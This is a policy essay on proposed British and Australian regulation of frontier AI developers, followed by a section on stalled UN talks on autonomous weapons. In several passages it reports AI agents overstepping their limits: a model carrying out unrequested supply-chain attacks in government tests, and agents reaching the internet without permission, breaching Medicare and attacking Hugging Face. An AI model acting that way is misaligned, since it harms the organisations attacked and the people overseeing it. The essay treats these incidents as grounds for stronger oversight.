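Neither Britain nor Australia has a law aimed at frontier AI developers, most of which are American. In November 2026, the Australian government and a committee of British MPs made much the same proposal eight days apart. A public institute would test the models, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

### What Britain's institute can and cannot do

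Britain already has an AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, research their risks and brief ministers, but they depend on developers for access.

Nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed in November 2023 to let governments evaluate their models before release (Jackson, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, 2025). But a Commons committee found in 2024 that the Institute had been unable to examine some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

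Access has since improved. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). His claim does not cover Chinese models. The Institute can test those without permission once their weights are public, but by then anyone else can download them too.

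Voluntary access let the Institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In a fully simulated setting, the testers recorded how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means breaking into an organisation by tampering with software it gets from someone else. They had not asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the task they had set. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

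OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, had found Astra better than Sol at staying within what users had authorised. Both findings may be right, because the two organisations set different tasks, and a stronger model can stray less often but still finish more of the attacks it begins. The Institute's figures are a poor guide to the public version, which keeps the filters, but they are a good reason not to rely on the developer's tests alone.

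The results became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen them sooner, but a business deciding whether to give Astra access to its servers could not. The testers could have asked OpenAI to delay the release, but they had no power to require it.

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would bring in legislation within a year, and one of its main purposes was to make the testing promises compulsory. A few months later, according to Jackson, unnamed Labour sources told the *Guardian* that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. By August 2026 Narayan said only that ministers would consider a law if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. Nobody can hold ministers to that unless they specify beforehand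 what would count as failure.

### The ten gaps

The strongest case for a British law so far is *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee has eleven members from three parties and is chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. It praises the Institute but points out that, under voluntary cooperation, companies don't have to provide early access to models, disclose incidents, or act if the Institute thinks a model is less safe than they do.

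The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies said they would not release unsafe models, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. But they apply different safety thresholds, and each decides whether its own systems meet them.

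The committee found ten gaps, which fall under four functions:

| Function | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|
| Setting limits | Definitions of unacceptable harm and thresholds of risk |
| Finding out | Legal power to get access to models; independent checks on developers' safety claims; compulsory reports of incidents and near misses; adequate protection for whistleblowers |
| Controlling development and release | Controls on training, testing and internal deployment; safety assessments before a high-risk system goes into use; power to restrict or halt unsafe work; stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
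| Answering for harm | Clear liability and ways for victims to get redress |

The MPs want more than California or the EU requires on two points. Developers would have to report near misses, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves out. The safeguards would also apply while a system is still in development. The EU's Act largely exempts that phase, and it was during development that OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare.

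The committee argues that these safeguards would help the economy grow, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is based on the top of a range from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the bottom of the range gives roughly £120 billion. The argument about trust is also weaker than the argument about safety, since hundreds of millions of people started using AI before any of these safeguards existed.

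### Who would decide, and how a stop would work

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Developers now judge both how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable, and the plan would separate those judgements. A scientist can estimate how often an agent will escape from a test, but has no special authority to decide how many escapes are acceptable.

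The weak point of this design is that it relies on ministers to set a clear limit. California's DMV asks whether a driverless car poses an "unreasonable risk" without defining the term, and ministers might find a similarly vague phrase convenient. The regulator would then have to make the political decision itself, probably in a hurry.

SCL lists proposed powers that would let the regulator require independent verification of a safety claim, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control.

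If this scheme had covered OpenAI in late May 2026, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, the company would have had to report the near miss. The Institute could have examined the records and advised on whether the test environment was secure. If it was not, the regulator could have ordered the riskiest tests to stop until an independent evaluator had checked the repair. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later, which left enough time for these steps, but only if staff had recognised that what they saw was worth reporting.

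With the power to delay a release, the burden would instead fall on the developer, which would have to support its safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. After release, a material change in the model's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment, and a bad result could lead to restrictions or suspension.

These orders would do very different amounts of harm. A pause in testing delays the developer, while suspending a service cuts off hospitals and businesses that may have built their work around it, as Anthropic's customers found when they lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. It would make sense to require less evidence for a pause than for a suspension, also because officials will know least during training. Parliament would have to set those standards and decide how long an order lasts and who hears an appeal. The MPs do say that companies, the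 public and Parliament are entitled to know what right there is to challenge an order.

For published weights a suspension comes too late, which is why the committee treats irreversible releases as a gap of their own.

### The government's answer so far

Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. The closest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read from a letter by the Institute to a group of MPs who chair parliamentary committees. The letter said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Institute added that it remained "highly uncertain", according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

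Burnham accepted much of the committee's diagnosis. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" he wants countries to agree on, including prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. At home, he also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with evaluation, but none of these steps is binding on companies.

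Burnham hopes the G20, the group of the largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. Byrne's committee also wants an international agreement, but warned that seeking one must not delay safeguards at home. The compact depends on Washington and Beijing, but a British bill could take effect whether or not they agree.

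### Australia's plan

Until recently, the Australian government relied on existing law and made targeted changes as harms emerged, an approach described in *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources). In July 2026 it promised national standards for AI (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). On 10 November, the day it accepted the Rapid Review of the Medicare breach, it said the standards would include compulsory duties for frontier developers.

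Piper Alderman counts six duties. A company would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework and keep to it
- adapt when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* had given it the milder role of evaluating new abilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The Office of AI in the prime minister's department coordinates the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*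 (2026).

The division of labour is close to the one Byrne's committee proposed, with the large exception that none of the six duties requires a company to obey an order to stop. Fines can make a company more careful next time, but they do not halt a test that is going wrong, so ministers should decide before drafting the bill whether the regulator also needs the power to order a stop.

The government has not said whether it will identify frontier companies by computing power, ability or revenue. It also has not defined "incident" or "rapidly", or set the size of the penalties or a start date. It expects to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the standards to parliament in 2027.

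A parliamentary committee has proposed some of the missing details. Its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), makes 46 recommendations. The committee wants evaluators to work inside developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. It would also extend "limited use" protection to mandatory company reports of possible unauthorised activity. This is a sensible trade-off, because learning about accidents matters more to a new regulator than winning its first case.

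The EU and California already have rules in force for frontier developers, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Australia could benefit from being third, because it can see which definitions have failed.

### Promises from the companies

Developers had meanwhile offered some of the same measures without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but according to NDTV Profit, nobody can enforce it in court.

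The other offer came from Dario Amodei, who had committed Anthropic on 12 September to accept embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a developer on an ongoing basis, unlike testers who receive a finished model. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could see what the British institute usually cannot, including failed tests, internal warnings and models the company never means to sell. An evaluator with an employee's access to OpenAI might have read the warning in late May. But OpenAI's leaders did not grasp its importance, so an outsider who saw only what reached them would have missed it too. Much depends on the terms of access. When OpenAI invited two research groups to examine the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to seven days in July.

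The table compares these offers with the public bodies:

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Funding | Power to stop | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Institute today | By agreement with each developer | Part of the government | Public money, about $80 million a year | None | Publishes test results; cannot make companies disclose |
| The British MPs' regulator | By law | New body, separate from the Institute | For a bill to settle | Pause training, block a release, suspend a service | Compulsory incident reports; a bill would settle how much the public sees |
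| Australia's regulator | By law | New body; the Institute does the assessments | Undecided | None announced | Companies publish frameworks and notify the government of incidents |
| White House accord | Whatever the company gives its auditor | External auditor, alongside the company's own board committee | Presumably the company | The company's alone | No legal duty |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially as wide as an employee's | Outsiders working by the company's permission | For the company and evaluators to agree | The company's alone | Depends on the agreement |

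The companies' promises have the advantage of speed, since they came within weeks of the summer's breaches, while Australia's bill is not due until 2027 and Britain has none. A legislature could also copy what works, as the Australian committee did when it proposed its own embedded evaluators. But a company can withdraw its permission just when an evaluator finds something serious. Amodei's call in November for compulsory testing suggests that he also sees this weakness.

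### Staff and capture

A regulator must understand the evidence before it can use its powers. Byrne's committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it assembles the right skills. Britain has made a better start than most. Its Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

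Australia is further behind. The Australian Computer Society wants the government to set requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked in the society's publication, Information Age, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society represents technology workers, so it has an interest in formal qualifications. The question is still fair, because the Institute and the regulator both need experts under the plan, and developers are trying to hire the same people.

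One way to avoid splitting the talent is to make the Institute the regulator. The LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed this because the Institute already has the expertise. It also called for Parliament to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, a far more drastic rule than anything in the MPs' report.

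The case for two bodies rests on candour and fairness. No British law obliges companies to show the Institute their models, and they might be less open if the same officials could shut them down. A body that has issued an order also has a reason to defend the tests behind it. American road safety separates the two roles. The NTSB investigated Uber's crash in Tempe but could not punish anyone, while a separate agency fined Cruise. But the more of its findings the Institute passes to a regulator, the less companies will treat it as a harmless research partner. Two bodies still seem better than one, provided the regulator has enough of its own specialists to question the Institute's evidence.

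Expertise brings the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Even without corruption, officials who learned the subject at a developer, depend on developers for information and may return to one for their next job can easily come to share its view of what is reasonable. SCL reports that a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in 2024. The committee wanted stronger governance inside the department and the regulators to guard against capture and "groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

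Some of the risk comes from governments. Australia's Institute is part of the industry department, and the government is trying to persuade AI companies to train their models in the country. An assessor who finds a serious fault may create a problem for colleagues who want the investment. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had a similar difficulty because it advised an agency that also paid for the research. A separate budget for the regulator would help, as would requiring it to publish its reasons when it rejects the Institute's advice. A compulsory levy on companies could fund the regulator without giving them a say over who worked there or which models it examined.

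### Reach over foreign companies

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as Byrne's committee acknowledges. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a service in Britain, but it could not easily pause a training run in another country, because a foreign court would have no obvious duty to enforce the order. Google DeepMind is the main exception because it is based in London, though its parent company is American.

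A government can get around part of this problem by setting conditions for access to its market. The duties Australia imposes would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there, so a company might have to report an accident in a foreign laboratory in order to sell in Australia. The parliamentary committee suggests that companies training overseas could meet the evaluation requirement through the network of national safety institutes. Developers would then not have to admit evaluators from every country where they have customers, but Australia would have to trust foreign institutes, some of which might have no legal right to the access Australia wants.

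A medium-sized market has limited bargaining power, because a company can leave if the rules cost it more than the market is worth. The country would then lose both the product and its influence over it. Albanese's government hopes that training in Australia would give it "access and influence". But the company would also gain influence over the government, because a government that has won a large data centre will not want to lose it.

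Britain could also lose its special access to American models. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said in September that this access is partly why the government wants to stay in step with Washington. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Britain had not signed a declaration, led by Finland and backed by more than 20 countries, calling for compulsory testing before release. Jones thought Britain could sign and then help to win American agreement.

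So the voluntary system gives British scientists unusual access and gives British ministers a reason not to replace it. But that access is less secure than it looks. In June the American government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and a similar order could shut out British evaluators as easily as customers. The Australian committee heard that export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect access even between close allies. A British statute would not remove that risk, since the American government could forbid companies from providing the access the statute required.

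### Keeping the rules current

Byrne's committee says that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology. Its proposal to reassess a system after any material change suits AI better than California's rules for driverless cars, which let a company install new driving software without fresh approval. But developers adjust their models constantly. If every adjustment counted as material, the regulator would be overwhelmed, and if the developer decided which ones counted, the rule would be weak where it mattered most. The regulator could instead publish a list of changes that always require reassessment, such as giving an agent new tools or removing a filter, and revise the list as it learned from incidents.

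Australia's sixth duty would go further by requiring companies to follow standards that are updated as the technology changes. Parliament would not have to pass a new law each time, but elected members would be approving duties whose content they had not seen. The EU deals with this problem by giving its Parliament and member governments a veto over the Commission's changes. Australia's parliamentary committee wants a permanent committee on AI, which could at least question the officials who rewrite the standards.

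### The case for existing regulators

Some people doubt that either country needs a new regulator. Britain's present policy is to regulate AI according to its use, through bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office for privacy, Ofcom for online safety and the Competition and Markets Authority. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged this approach right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

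The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that they know their sectors. A medicines regulator understands what happens when a hospital misreads a scan, and it already has inspectors, legal powers and relations with the people who will use the software. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how industries as different as health and law use AI. It might then apply one rule to all of them. Existing regulators can also act immediately, while a new body would take years to build.

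The lawyers were responding to a broader plan than the one from Byrne's committee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but nobody coordinates them, so people who are harmed may have nowhere to seek redress. It also found that developers have too much freedom to push liability onto the businesses that use their systems. It proposed a statutory body to oversee AI in every sector, with power to test systems before sale and withdraw risky ones. The objection about knowledge applies strongly to that body because it would need to understand hospitals, banks and prisons.

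This argument is much weaker against a regulator that deals only with a few frontier developers, because their training runs and internal tests do not belong to any sector. If an agent still in training had broken into a British version of the Medicare portal, the privacy regulator would have had little to investigate, because the files contained totals, not patients' records. The health regulator would have found no medical device, and Ofcom would have found no online service. All three could have acted properly within their powers, and the company would still have decided when to resume the tests.

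## Autonomous weapons: attempts at a ban before use

Britain and Australia can set conditions for companies that want to sell AI in their markets, but not for another country's army. A government that wants to restrict a weapon therefore has to persuade the states that would use it.

Governments often try to ban weapons before they are used through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike, with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 the members banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them widely. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule.

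### The laser ban of 1995

The blinding-laser protocol is very narrow. It forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. It also forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone. The ban protects people looking with the naked eye or through glasses, but not through binoculars. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes, which means the person cannot make out at 20 feet what most people can see at 200.

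Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, provided they take feasible precautions against blinding people. If such a laser blinds someone by accident, the army has not broken the ban.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye doctors, soldiers and lawyers to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle. American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers was legal. The Pentagon nevertheless renounced weapons designed to blind in September 1995, and the CCW's members adopted the protocol the next month.

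Revulsion at the injury was a major reason for this, but armies also gave up little. They could already disable soldiers in many other ways, and they could keep the lasers they valued most. American commanders had reason to fear a cheap device that could blind their own pilots.

States appear to have kept to the ban, and nobody has shown that an army has used blinding lasers widely since 1995. The United States said in 2018 that Chinese personnel in Djibouti had pointed lasers at its aircraft and slightly injured two airmen's eyes, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors, but China said its crew had only been measuring distance. Neither incident is publicly known to have caused permanent blindness, so neither clearly breached the protocol.

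This record is good, but the protocol is easy to comply with because it has no inspectors and does not forbid states to make or store the weapons. The record suggests that states will keep a promise that requires them to give up little.

### Thirteen years of mandates

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The wording of the later mandates comes from United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025), except for the latest, which comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

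| Year of decision | What members agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold informal meetings of experts, which took place from 2014 to 2016 |
| 2016 | Set up a formal expert group |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The group had only ten days of formal meetings a year. After the 2023 decision, Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the group would "continue to gather ideas" for three more years. That was too harsh, because the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, got members to work on a draft. But progress was slow, and Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegates still discussing a revised opening section that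 September.

Support for going further grew in the meantime. By September 2026, 76 states, including a majority of CCW members (70), wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation, which monitors the talks for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states in favour of binding law in general, including some that have not endorsed the draft.

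On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus. The report affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, requires "control and human judgment" over them, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Some members disliked the compromise, according to an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of any discussion of ethics. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the text good enough to start negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

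### Where the line falls

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person making those choices, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, and most military drones are not autonomous in this sense.

It is difficult to decide where ordinary automation ends. On the last day of the September session, in den Bosch explained the group's working description, according to a United Nations transcript. It classifies a system by what it "is capable of" doing, and the group rejected proposals to use its purpose or main function instead. He also distinguished between a group of targets that officers have chosen and a category of targets within which the weapon chooses. On that reading, the description would exclude a drone that can only attack one tank formation picked out by its operator, but would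 include a drone that can search a valley for any tank, even if its makers expected an operator to approve every strike.

The laser protocol judged a weapon by what it was designed to do, so armies could keep a powerful rangefinder even if it was capable of blinding someone. A test based on capability is harder to evade, because a manufacturer cannot escape it by describing an autonomous drone as a surveillance tool. But it also covers systems that hardly anyone wants to ban, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Any rule based on capability therefore has to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and states also have to negotiate which weapons belong in each group.

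China has long wanted very few weapons to fall in the banned group. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" weapons as having, among other traits, no way for anyone to stop them after launch and the ability to learn and expand their abilities on their own. Few generals would order such a weapon, so banning it would change very little.

Members also disagree about what human control requires. Russia told the September meeting that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct. Italy said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". The United States prefers to speak of human judgement, and its policy has called for "appropriate levels" of it since 2012.

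Even direct human approval of an attack can be a weak safeguard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet. A rule that only required a person to approve each attack would have allowed this one.

### The night of the word "negotiate"

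António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews. But only the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could give its expert group a new mandate, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva on 16 November.

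The CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the demand. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to optional guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026).

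A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes how that proposal was weakened. On Friday afternoon the draft text referred to a "framework protocol". During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning it was an instrument that members would "negotiate" and would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three neither was in the text.

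Under the final mandate, the expert group must "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Members also told the group to "elaborate, by consensus" in 2021, but at that time "possible measures" were enough. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said delay put civilians at risk. Both descriptions fit, but Russia or the United States can use the same veto in 2028.

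The other powers' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, and Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law. But France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and IBTimes UK names France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Britain spoke in September only of preserving consensus. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology, while Turkey opposed a binding instrument outright. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that, of the two main opponents, Russia had acted in bad faith while the United States had looked for a text everyone could accept.

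Russia had reason to stop other states from writing a protocol, although it could have refused to join one. A treaty can make a weapon disreputable and harder to export even for states outside it, as the landmine ban did.

### What armies already use

Some weapons that choose their own targets are older than the talks. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without human approval. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Both weapons attack objects in fairly predictable surroundings, and few governments have called for removing them.

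The war in Ukraine has made weapons more autonomous since 2022. When jamming cuts the radio link, some drones can follow a target that the operator has already chosen and complete the attack on their own. Israel and the United States have used AI to help pick targets in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3, which puts the number of strikes in the tens of thousands. In these cases people still chose or approved the targets, at least formally, but nobody outside the armed forces can check how carefully they did so.

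Claims that weapons have killed people entirely on their own are much less certain. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that they had attacked without one or that anyone had died in such an attack, and the manufacturer said a person has to approve each strike. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently are already deployed in some conflict zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but these drones may still be attacking under an operator's control. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence that armies were using fully autonomous lethal weapons.

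An attack by an autonomous drone can look the same as one by a piloted drone, so the lack of proof that autonomous drones have been used is not very reassuring. The UN attributed 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones, but WUWM says people still control these weapons, even if remotely. The figure is therefore evidence of the harm cheap drones can do to civilians, but it doesn't show the effect of autonomy.

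### The arguments for a ban in advance

The ICRC's practical objection is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, which an officer can hardly do without knowing what a weapon will hit. Opponents of a ban answer that armies test their weapons and have no use for unreliable ones. This is reassuring for a missile defence system that does one thing, but less so for software that armies update during a war. France and the United States both named the review of modified systems as a question the expert group had not settled.

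Advocates of a ban also appeal to human dignity. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told WUWM that letting an algorithm decide who dies is wrong in a way that better technology cannot fix. One reply is that an artillery crew shelling a position doesn't consider the dignity of each soldier in it either, and that a civilian would rather live than be killed by a thoughtful person. Ordinary war does fall short of this ideal, but that does not make it acceptable to build a machine that searches for people who match a profile. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on weapons that target people.

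The third worry is that nobody may answer for an unlawful killing, the military version of the responsibility gap. Hinds says that a commander remains accountable because a machine cannot be. States that oppose new law can use her argument to say the problem is solved. But a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, so a court might acquit a commander who relied in good faith on a tested weapon. Deaths caused by human error can also go unprosecuted. When an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its staff and prosecuted none. Autonomy would probably make such outcomes more common. A narrower rule could help by requiring a named officer to set the targets, area and duration of each attack and keep a record.

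### The arguments for waiting

Russia mainly argues that existing law already applies and that nobody has made a convincing case for restrictions in advance. The first claim is true, and even treaty supporters accept it. But general rules also applied to lasers in 1988, and American lawyers read them as allowing attacks on soldiers' eyes. The protocol was useful because it settled what the general rules left open. States now disagree similarly about how much control the law requires.

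Opponents have also argued that a ban would be premature because nobody could define the weapon. That objection has weakened. In September the United States itself praised the new description as flexible and clear. But the description is still provisional, and diplomats can accept wording in a discussion paper that they would reject in a criminal code.

The most serious argument against an early ban is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long pointed out that a robot has no fear of death and doesn't need to shoot first when it is unsure. Russia also told the September meeting that such weapons could do less harm. If this is right, an early ban would lead to more deaths, as delaying safer cars might.

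Nobody has good evidence that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. The ICRC warns that current systems do not understand context as people do and may misidentify targets. Precision also helps only if the army using the weapon wants to spare civilians. Supporters of a ban can concede that some future system might do better and still ask its makers to prove it before an army uses it on people, much as California requires self-driving cars to be tested with a safety driver before they are tested without one. The comparison has limits, because officials can learn little from a peacetime trial about how a weapon would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

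### Why the lasers were easier

Both efforts took place in the same forum under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why they ended differently. The rule allows a few reluctant powerful states to block an agreement, but in 1995 those states were willing to accept one.

| | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Narrow, based on design and a specific injury | Broad, based on capability, and provisional |
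| Military value | Small, with many substitutes | Large, especially where the enemy jams radio links |
| Civilian uses | Many, but few need a beam designed to blind | Navigation, image recognition and cheap drones, all useful in weapons |
| Verification | No inspectors, but injuries can reveal a breach | The difference may be a software setting |

Military value probably explains most of the difference. A Ukrainian or Russian commander who gives up autonomy may lose drones whenever the other side jams them, whereas armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers. During the talks, militaries have also invested in autonomous functions and built habits around them, which has made a broad ban harder each year.

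The clear definition mattered because it let states give up the part they did not need and keep the rest. No wording could separate the two as cleanly for autonomous weapons, because the ability that worries the ICRC is the one armies want. The ICRC's proposal comes closest. It would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others, which would still allow missile defences.

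Civilian use of a technology affects how well a weapons ban works more than whether countries can agree on one. Lasers were in shops, hospitals and factories by 1995, and that did not prevent a ban on blinding laser weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, says that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build autonomous weapons. A treaty could stop an arms company from selling a finished weapon, but not a militia from adding image-recognition software to a commercial drone.

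States agreed to the laser protocol without any verification provisions, so verification cannot be the deciding factor either. But breaches of a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to detect than laser injuries, which a doctor can recognise from burns on the retina, because a crater looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. States would have to rely on design records and logs held by the army they suspected. A government that expects its rivals to cheat therefore has another reason to refuse a ban.

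### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters could try to get around the veto. In September, Panama suggested that members look at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the 128 members call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 members that backed the draft are a majority. But by long practice such a conference would also adopt its text by consensus, so the same deadlock might recur there.

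The alternative is a treaty negotiated elsewhere, perhaps through the General Assembly, where Anews reports that campaigners see a way forward. Governments also went elsewhere to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the landmine ban reduced production and trade well beyond its members. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly restrain countries that buy drones from others, though it probably wouldn't restrain Russia in a war it was trying to win.

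Even a successful ban can weaken when the weapon becomes useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all of which border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion.
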